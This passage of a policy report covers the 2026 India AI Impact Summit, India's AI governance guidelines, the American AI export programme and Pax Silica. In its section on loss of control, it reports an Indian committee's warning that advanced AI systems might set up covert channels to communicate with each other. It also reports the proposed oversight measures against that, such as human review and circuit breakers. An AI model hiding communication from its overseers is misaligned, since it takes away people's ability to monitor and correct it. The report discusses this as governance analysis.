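The inclusion group focused on people whom AI systems serve badly because of their language, disability, sex or location. Rajesh Aggarwal, the top civil servant in the state of Maharashtra, chaired it for India. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who directs his country's communications office, spoke at its meeting in Hyderabad, according to The Hans India's *IndiaAI, MeitY, IITH host working group meeting on inclusion for social empowerment*.

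Its main product, the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, is a voluntary platform for governments and other organisations that want to support practical projects. The alliance promotes AI that is "inclusive by design". Designers plan from the start for people who cannot read, see well or speak the dominant language, because adapting a finished product later usually costs more and works less well. At the summit, BHASHINI and Current AI, a partnership that funds public-interest AI, demonstrated a handheld prototype designed this way. A user asks it aloud about nearby objects or surroundings, and it answers in one of several languages. The developers then opened the design to start-ups that wanted to improve it.

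The summit's casebook on gender contains 23 tools with a measurable effect for women, according to UN India's *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI*. Christine Arab, a regional director at UN Women, warned at the launch that when fewer women help build AI systems, fewer products reflect women's lives.

Arab's point was about who builds the tools, and an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues makes a similar one about language. When a model performs badly in, say, a tribal language, the usual remedy is to add more data in that language. The essay argues that the problem starts earlier, with who produces material in the language, who digitises it and who takes part in making the data. A company can't buy a dataset for a language that people rarely write down and whose speakers nobody has recorded. Testing models in more of these languages would only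 confirm that they perform poorly.

The essay's proposed remedy is to invest in the communities and institutions that make good datasets possible, which is slow and costs money. The alliance can bring governments together to discuss such work, but a member still has to fund it.

### Science

The science group started from the fact that researchers in many countries cannot make full use of AI because they lack compute, their data sit in incompatible systems, or their universities have too few people with the right skills. IndiaAI's *Science Working Group* warns that discovery could become concentrated in a few places while everyone else remains a "dependent user". It adds that results are often hard to reproduce. A laboratory without access to the original model or data cannot check a finding before relying on it, such as in flood forecasting.

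Singapore, which chaired the group with India and Canada, describes the resulting Network of AI for Science Institutions in MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a factsheet from its digital ministry. The network is virtual, and researchers in universities and companies will use a shared digital platform to exchange methods and examples, pool resources, publish open results, and look for partners and funding. Singapore expects it to connect existing schemes for scientific cooperation rather than replace them.

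A biologist at a small university could use such a network to find a partner abroad with a suitable model and some spare computing time. Getting the computing time would be harder than finding the partner, because an institution would have to give it away, and a voluntary network cannot require this. The network could do a lot of good for little money by sharing methods and open results, but it is less likely to change who has the compute.

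### The Global AI Impact Commons

The group on economic growth and social good chose a narrower problem, which IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* calls the "pilot-to-scale" gap. A hospital or district successfully tries out a tool with a grant and a keen team, but then the grant ends and nobody else adopts the tool. Singh and colleagues call this "pilot purgatory" and add that countries rarely learn systematically from each other's trials.

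The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI uses that have brought measurable benefits. It is based on the idea that countries in the Global South have similar problems, such as overstretched health services, uneven schooling and fragile farm supply chains. A tool that works in one of them therefore has a fair chance of working in another, perhaps a better chance than a tool designed for a rich country with fast internet and plenty of doctors.

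Every entry lists the main outcomes, the measures behind them and the organisations that took part. It also sets out the technology, money and staff another country would need for a successful rollout. This last part is the most valuable, because publicity about AI projects seldom includes it. The common format should also let an official compare two tools that do the same job, but only if their developers measured the same thing. For example, one may report hours saved and the other the share of satisfied users.

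Adalat AI, an Indian tool that transcribes court proceedings, shows how this could work. According to Singh and colleagues, its entry in the Commons covers both its success in India and the conditions that contributed to it. Two of these conditions would matter to an African justice ministry deciding whether to try the tool. Many African countries share India's history of common law, the system based on judges' earlier decisions that Britain brought to its colonies, so their court procedures are often similar to India's. The tool also needs only modest resources. For these reasons, Singh and colleagues consider it highly replicable in Africa, where pilots are already under way.

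She would still have a lot to check. Kenya and Ghana have common-law courts, but Senegal and Mozambique inherited their legal systems from France and Portugal, and a tool built around Indian procedure may suit their courts poorly. Even in Kenya, a witness may speak Swahili or Luo, so software trained on Indian speech would need new recordings and tests. One wrong word in a transcript can change what a witness seems to have admitted. She would also want to know which delays the tool had reduced in India. Faster transcripts save judges time, but they do little to reduce the backlog if most cases are waiting for a judge.

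### Objections to the Commons

The African trials of Adalat AI are pilots, so they could stall like many others. IndiaAI names four barriers to wider use: missing capacity, scattered knowledge, incompatible systems, and poorly aligned incentives. A catalogue directly addresses only scattered knowledge. An official can learn what a tool requires and still lack the budget or staff for it. An accurate list of requirements could still stop governments from starting pilots that they could never afford to expand. That would save money but fall short of the organisers' hope of taking tools from pilots to whole populations.

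A more serious weakness is that the Commons collects successes. If ten districts try similar advice services for farmers and one raises its yields, a catalogue of successes will include only that one, and readers will overestimate the chance of repeating it. Official claims already have this problem. The Press Information Bureau writes that AI advice has brought productivity gains of "up to 30–50%" in selected state projects, including in Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra. Because these are the best results from selected projects, another government can learn little from them about what to expect.

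Singh and colleagues propose that the Commons add "failure stories" about tools that missed their goals, harmed users or closed down. This would help, but few ministries or companies will volunteer their own. The curators might do better to ask every contributor what went wrong, or to pay independent researchers to follow up the entries after a year or two. In the meantime, a list of successes still gives busy officials a shortlist of tools to investigate.

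The last objection is about upkeep. AI tools change quickly, so within a year an entry may have the wrong price or describe a model that its supplier has withdrawn. Singh and colleagues write that the Commons will need continuous checking, a permanent institution and stable funding, which implies that it did not yet have them. A website costs very little next to a data centre, so India could pay for it alone. But other governments may trust the catalogue less if one country funds it and chooses the entries, particularly when that country's own companies appear in it. Shared funding from several contributing countries would be harder to arrange but probably more durable.

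### After the summit

The summit website lists IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, which include the reskilling principles, the inclusion alliance, the science network and papers on subjects such as child safety. It is much less clear what has happened to them since. In a May 2026 brief, South Centre welcomed the outcomes but wrote that they needed effective implementation to make a difference to people's lives. It still described the inclusion alliance as "proposed".

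Governments may have acted even though no results are visible. A labour ministry can use the transitions playbook without announcing it, and scientific partnerships usually take more than ten months to produce findings. The Commons had a head start because it opened with entries on tools people were already using. The figures to watch for the Commons are how many entries its curators update and how many tools a second country adopts after finding them there.

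India has also pursued the same aims elsewhere. It is one of ten countries piloting the AI for Good Lab of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and it held a workshop with the agency in New Delhi in October 2026. The communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, said there that the true measure of AI would be the number of lives it improves, not the size of its models, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Participants also discussed a "sandbox", a controlled setting where developers can check that a tool is fair, robust and safe before many people use it. If the ten countries publish what they find, including which tools fail, they could supply the evidence that the Commons lacks.

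## India's 2025 AI governance guidelines as the host's model

India also offered its AI governance guidelines as a model for other countries. Under the guidelines, a government deals with AI's risks mainly through existing laws and regulators. The guidelines say this approach "could benefit countries in the Global South". By the end of 2026, however, the Indian government was planning the kind of AI law that the guidelines had described as unnecessary.

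### Origins and legal status

*India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) traces its origins to an advisory group that the government set up in 2023. MeitY published a subcommittee's draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a new committee to review them and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it. The other ten listed members were mostly officials or government advisers, but included a law firm partner and the co-founder of a technology think tank. No listed member represented a consumer or human rights organisation.

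MeitY released the guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). Some later accounts, including IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), date them to 2026, probably because of the summit. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary issued the day before the summit opened, describes the guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026".

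The guidelines are recommendations and have no legal force. A company that ignores them faces no penalty unless it also breaks one of the existing laws the committee relies on.

### The seven principles

The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

| Principle | What it means for developers and users of AI |
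|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | Earn trust at every stage, from the underlying model to the people who use the finished tool |
| People first | Keep final human control as far as possible, and design for the people the system serves |
| Innovation over restraint | Go ahead with responsible projects when other considerations are equal |
| Fairness and equity | Test for bias, especially against marginalised communities |
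| Accountability | Accept responsibility according to one's role, the risk of harm and the care the law requires |
| Understandable by design | Explain how the system works and what it means for the user, as far as is technically feasible |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Build in safeguards, detect anomalies early and prefer small, efficient models where possible |

"Innovation over restraint" is the most distinctive of these principles. It works as a tie-breaker, but a project's benefits and risks are rarely equal, and regulators often do not know how large the risks are. If they treat that uncertainty as a tie, they will usually favor expected benefits over unproven risks. The committee leans this way when it tells regulators to prioritize "real and present harm".

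The principle on explanations applies only as far as is "technically feasible". This is a large exception because developers cannot fully explain why a foundation model gives a particular answer, so the least understandable systems face the weakest standard.

### How the approach works

The committee wants regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The Reserve Bank, for instance, would handle AI in banking, and the securities regulator would handle it in trading. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing laws already cover many harms. For example, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a face or voice, can be charged under the Information Technology Act of 2000 or the criminal code.

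The committee also found gaps. Sex selection before birth is illegal in India, but people could misuse AI scan analysis to find out a foetus's sex, so the committee wants a review of the law on prenatal tests. It also wants to update the Information Technology Act, which protects "intermediaries" from liability for other people's content. The term covers search engines and even cyber cafes, but it is a poor fit for a system that writes its own content.

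The committee supplements these laws with voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. Companies that adopt them might receive public recognition, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox. Regulators could later make some of the measures compulsory.

The most unusual part of the approach is "techno-legal" regulation, which builds legal rules into software so that they are hard to break. The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which began in finance. When a customer agrees to share her bank records, the system records her consent in a digital token, and the data can move only with that consent.

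The committee considered applying DEPA to the data developers use to train AI models. This would make their use of personal data easier to audit, but privacy tools can reduce a model's performance, and DEPA has little effect on what people do with a model after training. MeitY's secretary, Krishnan, later launched a handbook on DEPA for AI training on 31 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

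### An example: a bank's lending model

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide who gets small loans. The bank turns down a street vendor because many borrowers in her district have repaid late, although she has always repaid on time. The Reserve Bank regulates such lending, and its 2022 guidelines on digital lending require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions. If the bank used her personal data without permission, it may have broken the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, though the government had not yet brought the act into force when the committee wrote. If the bank misled her about the loan, she could complain under consumer law.

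These rules may not help her if the bank was honest and had her consent but used an unfair model. Ravindran and colleagues list several laws that could apply to discrimination by AI hiring tools, but none for discrimination in lending. They write that the Reserve Bank's lending rules "are now expected" to include fairness audits and disclosure for AI credit scoring, which suggests banks did not yet have these duties.

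It is also unclear who would be liable, because the bank may have bought its model from a software company that had adapted a foreign foundation model. The committee favours "graded" liability, which depends on each company's role, the risk it could foresee and the care it took, but this still has to be written into law. It also notes that the Reserve Bank's committee called for a "tolerant" approach to a company's first or one-off errors. That may encourage banks to admit their mistakes, but it would not get the vendor her loan.

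### The three bodies

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, and more resources for the AI Safety Institute, which does technical work. Under the guidelines, none of these bodies can fine a company or ban a product, because enforcement remains with ministries and sector regulators.

MeitY set up the governance group on 13 April 2026, almost two months after the summit, as the AI Governance and Economic Group. According to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the group coordinates policy across government, studies gaps in the law and issues guidelines to keep companies accountable under existing laws. It also has economic tasks that the committee had not proposed, which are to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" and to assess the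 effects on jobs in advance. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from an association of privacy professionals, calls the group India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy.

The committee wanted the government's principal scientific adviser to chair the group, with seats for the Reserve Bank, the competition authority and other regulators. Instead, Vaishnaw chairs it as IT minister, and no regulator has a seat. A minister can probably get other departments to act more easily than an adviser could. But the group has to coordinate the sector regulators that India's approach depends on without having them as members.

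The expert committee was formed the same day. It advises the governance group on policy design, regulation and India's position in international forums, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). MeitY (2026) appointed its own secretary as chair, along with two professors, one of them Ravindran, and representatives of three industry associations. The guidelines had also called for experience in law, public administration and national security. Industry therefore has half the seats, and no member represents the people whom AI might harm.

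Both bodies existed by December 2026, but neither appears to have published minutes or advice, so it is hard to tell how active they are.

The AI Safety Institute already existed in 2025, when Ravindran's committee called it "recently established". The committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, run training programmes and represent India in the international network of such institutes. The committee did not propose letting the institute demand access to a company's model or delay a release.

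Official accounts of the institute are inconsistent. The committee described it as already existing, but three months later PIB listed it among the new institutions that the guidelines recommend. IANS described it similarly in October 2026, but also reported government projects on deepfake detection, bias and risk assessment under the IndiaAI Mission. Related research was therefore under way, but it is unclear whether the institute was testing advanced models by December.

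### Loss of control and other severe risks

Ravindran and colleagues list loss of control among six categories of AI risk, alongside national security threats such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They warn that advanced systems might create covert ways to communicate with each other and cause "disruptive loss of control". Most of their remedies apply when organisations deploy AI. They recommend human review at critical decision points, regular testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. They suggest automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people to intervene, as in high-speed trading.

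These measures would suit a power company that lets an AI system help run its grid, but they would do less about a frontier model that is already dangerous when its developer releases it. The committee encourages companies to publish their risk assessments but does not require them to test a model before release, and it sets no capability threshold above which stricter rules would apply.

The committee's reliance on evidence adds to this problem. The committee wants India to assess risks from "empirical evidence of harm" and to collect that evidence in a national database of AI incidents. This should work well for deepfakes and biased hiring tools, which cause many separate harms that analysts can count, but a catastrophe might come without smaller incidents beforehand. The committee does recommend foresight research and simulation exercises, which could help officials prepare for events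 without precedent. India has little influence over developers in the United States and China, so controlling how Indian organisations use those developers' models may be the most it can do alone.

### The case for and against the model

A government that adopts India's approach can start immediately through its existing regulators. The Reserve Bank, for example, already supervises banks and can change its lending rules without waiting for parliament. A general AI act could take years to pass, and its definitions might soon be out of date. The approach also suits a country with few AI specialists, since a new regulator would have to compete for them with existing agencies and private companies. Techno-legal controls may help too, because software can check consent in millions of transactions that inspectors would not see.

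But a shortage of specialists is also a reason to doubt the model. The central bank, the securities regulator and the medical research council would each need staff who understand AI, whereas a single AI regulator could bring those specialists together. The committee admits that public officials "often do not have the technical grounding" to evaluate AI purchases or manage the risks. The AI Safety Institute could solve much of the problem by giving every regulator technical advice, but it would need enough staff and money.

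The main weakness is enforcement, as the Indian government largely concedes. PIB writes that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that users often have no accessible and effective redress. The committee responds that transparency reports, parliamentary hearings and scrutiny from competitors can also put pressure on companies. Such pressure may work on a large company with a reputation to protect, but probably not on an obscure lending app.

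Some of the existing rules are strict. Organisations must report cybersecurity incidents, including those that affect AI systems in critical infrastructure, to the government's computer emergency response team within six hours. But the committee proposed no similar duty for other harms from AI. It wants organisations to report these to the national database voluntarily, without the threat of penalties. This should produce more honest reports, but it does not compensate the people harmed.

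Ravindran and colleagues recommend that the government require complaint procedures that offer help in several languages and answers within a reasonable time. These would give the street vendor a way to complain, though only a law or a regulator can compel the bank to offer one. The committee also suggested that MeitY might publish a schedule for complying with its accountability measures within 9 to 12 months, or by about November 2026. By then the ministry was preparing to consult the public on new regulation.

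### Changes in 2026

India had tightened its rules on deepfakes before the summit. The new rules for online platforms cover AI-generated content and require faster removal of harmful material, according to PIB. A deepfake victim therefore has a clearer remedy than the rejected borrower, because the platform has a legal duty to act. But removing a video from one platform does not identify its maker or delete copies that people have already saved.

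On 19 December 2025, the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need one AI law for all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). In late April 2026, however, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new governance group would press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models.

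Vaishnaw announced the new position on 8 October 2026, when he said that the "time has come" to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, which would be the foundation of a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He wanted the paper to focus on safety and singled out deepfakes as a danger. But he kept much of the 2025 approach, saying that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry should be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks.

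On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes notes that he did not explain what had changed his mind or say what duties companies would have.

The consultation paper is now about a month late. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. If officials are revising the paper in response to the newest models, it may cover severe risks more fully than the guidelines did.

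Work on copyright has also stalled. Ravindran's committee left the question of whether developers may train models on protected works to another government committee, which is still considering it. That committee completed its first working paper in December 2025 and was due to publish a second by February 2026. It had still not prepared the second paper in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

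India could pass an AI law and still keep the guidelines. The committee's long-term steps include new laws for emerging risks, and the sector regulators could help enforce an AI law. But other governments may want to see the consultation paper before they copy the 2025 model, since India went from rejecting an AI law to planning one in less than a year.

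## The American case for adoption without global governance

The American delegation agreed with its hosts that countries should adopt AI quickly and leave regulation mostly to existing national authorities. It went much further than India in rejecting international oversight, and it also had technology to sell.

### The argument

Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States on Friday 20 February, shortly before the expected leaders' statement, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House published his speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He presented it as a continuation of Vice President J. D. Vance's 2025 Paris speech, which urged governments to turn from safety to opportunity.

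Kratsios said that developing countries were falling behind rich ones in using AI because AI infrastructure is expensive and they have too few people who can deploy it well. He argued that governments should therefore get good tools into use quickly, and that central international control would slow them down. In his view, policies built around "speculative risks" protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he believes the world left largely unused for decades out of fear. He also warned that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny.

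Kratsios said that governments need policies that earn the public's trust, and that the Trump administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He preferred separate rules for each sector that update existing law, and he insisted that governance "must be local". Apart from its hostility to international bodies, this position is close to India's 2025 guidelines.

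The rest of Kratsios's case was about independence. He called complete self-sufficiency "unrealistic for any country" because AI depends on so many different technologies. He argued that a country that tries to build all of them before it joins the market will fall behind and may fail anyway. Instead, he said, it should buy the best components now, keep sensitive data within its borders and under its control, and let its own companies develop alternatives. He called this "strategic autonomy" and said that the United States did not want to lock customers in to American suppliers. He said of the infrastructure that American companies build abroad, "They build it; it's yours."

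Kratsios's point about self-sufficiency is well supported. Even American companies have most of their advanced chips made in Taiwan, using machines from the Netherlands. His case against global governance is weaker. He described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination, but a symbolic effort cannot slow anyone's adoption of AI. The one body he named, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for discussion and cannot stop a country from using AI. The nuclear comparison also partly weakens his argument. Public fear of nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so better safety might have helped the technology spread. Kratsios himself named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States.

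### The delegation and its offers

Kratsios led a delegation that included Jacob Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kimmitt first visited Bengaluru to meet American and Indian technology companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Under Secretary Kimmitt Leads ITA Delegation to Bangalore* (2026). The delegation Kratsios announced on 5 February also included the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of advanced chips, according to B360 Nepal's *White House adviser Michael Kratsios to lead US delegation* (2026). The White House did not name him among the participants.

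The delegation's main offer was the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Kratsios announced four additions to it.

| Initiative | Run by | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | Commerce Department | A place for a buying country's leading AI companies in its American package |
| US Tech Prosperity Corps | Peace Corps | Volunteers who help partner countries use AI in public services |
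| New finance | Treasury, Export-Import Bank, Development Finance Corporation and others | A World Bank fund for countries that struggle to adopt AI, and other financing programmes |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own |

Some accounts, such as Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), call the volunteer scheme the Tech Corps. The finance and the volunteers match the two barriers Kratsios had identified, cost and skills. But neither he nor the White House gave a budget for any of the four measures, so no one could tell in February how much they would do.

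The United States also had its own reasons for the offer. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Kimmitt said that the United States must export its AI to allies to keep leading in the field. The programme also aims to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

### How an export package would work

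An export package bundles products and services that cover every layer of the AI "stack", the set of technologies an AI service needs. An American company, the "anchor member", assembles a consortium of suppliers and submits the package to the Commerce Department. The *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the department's International Trade Administration, sets out who may supply each layer. Under American law, "countries of concern" include China and Russia.

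| Layer | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, networks and cloud services | Normally at least 51 per cent American content by value |
| Data preparation and labelling | No supplier from a country of concern |
| AI models | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | No supplier from a country of concern |

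If Kenya's health ministry wanted an AI service to answer patients' questions in Swahili, American officials would show it a menu of approved packages and could help it negotiate with a consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. If the ministry already had a data centre, it could buy only the package's other layers. The consortium would apply for any export licences, which the Bureau of Industry and Security would process ahead of others, and American officials could refer the deal to a public lender. A Kenyan company could install and maintain the system unless its majority owner was from a country of concern.

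The Commerce Department guarantees none of this help. A consortium on the menu may fail to get a licence or a loan, and the buyer may choose someone else. The International Trade Administration asks each consortium to explain who will build, own and operate the system, but does not require the buyer to own any of it. Kratsios's promise that the customer would own the infrastructure therefore depends on the contract. The Kenyan ministry could end up owning a data centre or renting a service from an American cloud company.

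The National Champions Initiative is also narrower than it sounded in New Delhi, where Kratsios said that no country would have to choose between the American stack and its own AI industry. The International Trade Administration will let a foreign company supply the main hardware or a model as a national champion only "in exceptional cases", when American officials decide that this serves the United States, and only in a package for the company's home country. An Indian developer could therefore supply a model as a national champion in India's package but not in Kenya's. It could still sell applications to Kenya through a consortium, and an American company could deploy the developer's model there if the weights were open.

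American companies were keen to join the AI export program. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected, and that officials worried they had too few staff. In November the department chose 33 consortia with a total of 19 anchor companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (Prokerala, 2026). It also announced a second route, opening on 30 November, for groups that form around a particular deal and need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

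Microsoft and IBM already sell all over the world, so their sales through the AI exports programme will not prove that it made a difference. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned in June that the government might be approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would have more effect on poorer buyers, who may be unable to buy without a loan.

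### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and chips to energy and shipping. The State Department launched it in December 2025 without India. India joined on 20 February 2026 at a ceremony alongside the summit, where Krishnan signed for India and Gor and Helberg for the United States, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. The two governments also signed a bilateral addendum, the AI Opportunity Partnership. India's foreign ministry said the agreements reaffirmed a shared commitment to resilient supply chains, critical minerals and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026).

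At the ceremony, Helberg said the alliance rejected "weaponised dependency", Greater Kashmir reported. He meant that no country should be able to coerce others by threatening to cut off something they need. Members worry most about China, which refines most of the world's rare earths.

Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands had joined the alliance by its second summit in June, bringing the total to more than 20 countries, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). Helberg described the alliance at the summit as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and the summit launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity favouring "pro-growth" policies, as Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) reports.

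On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed to protect infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications, as well as sensitive technology, including software and technical knowledge, that could give a hostile power a military or economic advantage. They called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets, and for more diverse suppliers. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, secure hubs, and security and resilience.

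India gains little immediately from the declaration. It received no investment, manufacturing contract or automatic access to controlled technology, as Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out. The alliance's funding is also uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

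The signatories did not name China, but in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused them of forming "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. The alliance also faces opposition in the Philippines, a partner country, where tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026).

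The United States supports some international coordination on AI. Through Pax Silica, it has proposed shared working groups and a common framework for deciding which technologies to protect, but only among partners it invites and on subjects it considers urgent. Its disagreement with the United Nations is therefore partly about who takes part and who leads.

### Why Washington endorsed the declaration

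Brookings found the American endorsement of the New Delhi Declaration noteworthy because the Trump administration had criticised multilateral organisations and left several. The administration does not seem to have said publicly why it endorsed this text after refusing the one in Paris, so any explanation has to rest on indirect evidence.

The declaration repeatedly describes its terms as voluntary, which may have reassured American lawyers but does little by itself to explain the American endorsement. The Paris statement was not binding either, so a government that objected only to legal obligations could have endorsed both texts.

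There is better evidence that the subject matter made the difference. The New Delhi text lacks the language on safety and governance that the United States reportedly objected to in Paris. Kratsios attacked both ideas in his speech, and Washington had also declined to back the International AI Safety Report. The declaration largely calls for cheaper and wider access to AI, which suits the United States because it wants to export AI.

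The wider relationship with India probably helped too, since it would have been awkward to refuse the host's declaration a day after welcoming India into Pax Silica, an American-led alliance. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) described the Pax Silica ceremony as a sign that the two countries were resetting ties after a turbulent year, and Roy's *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (2026) linked it to an easing of their disputes. Raja Mohan's *India and the United States* (2026), a brief from a research institute in Singapore, sees it as part of a renewed technology relationship and adds that India's engineers, data and large market make the country indispensable to Washington.

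But the evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, and nobody has shown that one signature was exchanged for the other. Good relations with the host were also not enough in Paris, where the United States did not sign even though France is a treaty ally. Most likely, the wording removed American objections and the relationship with India gave the United States a reason to join. The Trump administration was also only three weeks old at the time of the Paris summit and may have wanted to break publicly with its predecessor's policy, which it had less need to do a year later.

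### The objection about sovereignty

Critics of the American offer reply that a country which depends on American suppliers is not sovereign, however good the technology is. The United States could refuse an export licence, a company could withdraw a model, or a later president could change the rules.

In his speech, Kratsios praised Trump for repealing the previous administration's "diffusion framework", a set of export rules that, he said, had put partners such as India in a second tier. The repeal was good for India, but it also showed that India's access to chips could change with an American election. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips again to close a loophole (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

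The United States may also attach political conditions. In New Delhi, Kratsios told Jett and Perlo that every country would want to "chart their own AI destiny". *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that by August the State Department had prepared a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a June statement on AI opportunity. The letter would tell them to choose between the American coalition and a rival Chinese one. A government that must give up one supplier to keep another has less autonomy than Kratsios promised.

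The American reply is that every realistic option involves some dependence, because a country that refuses American technology must either use Chinese technology, which carries similar risks, or wait years for its own. Kratsios would add that customers can keep their data at home, adapt American open-source models to their own languages, and include their own companies in the package.

How good this reply is depends on what a country buys. If the Kenyan ministry owns its servers and runs an open-weight model on them, it can keep using both after a quarrel with Washington, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. It would still struggle to replace broken chips or get better ones. If it rents a closed model through an American cloud service, it could lose the service overnight. Controlling its data and storing all of them in Nairobi would protect patients' privacy but would not prevent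 the cutoff.

### American policy since the summit

The administration has not changed its position on global governance, but it has begun to ask more of American companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* The export programme is now called "American SI Exports", according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

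The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

This is a change from February, when Kratsios spoke of "risk-focused obsessions". It still fits his view that governance should be local, since the commitments are between an American president and American companies. But by Kratsios's own count, more than three quarters of the users of the leading American AI platforms live in other countries. Those countries' governments would benefit from good audits, but the accord gives them no say over the standards and no right to see the results.

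## What Europe, China, the middle powers and the United Nations wanted

Most of the other governments in New Delhi also wanted AI to spread, but many feared relying on American or Chinese suppliers. Macron urged countries such as France and India to find their own path. China and the UN Secretary-General wanted more of the work on AI to go through the United Nations, an idea Kratsios attacked. Britain came mainly to promote the use of AI. It endorsed the declaration without saying why, a year after refusing to join the Paris statement.

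### France and the European Union

Macron spoke at the opening ceremony in New Delhi on 19 February, the day before Kratsios. He said that no country has to serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models and download its citizens' data, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Earlier that week in Mumbai, he had said that neither France nor India wanted to "be subjected to any form of hegemony", DW reported.

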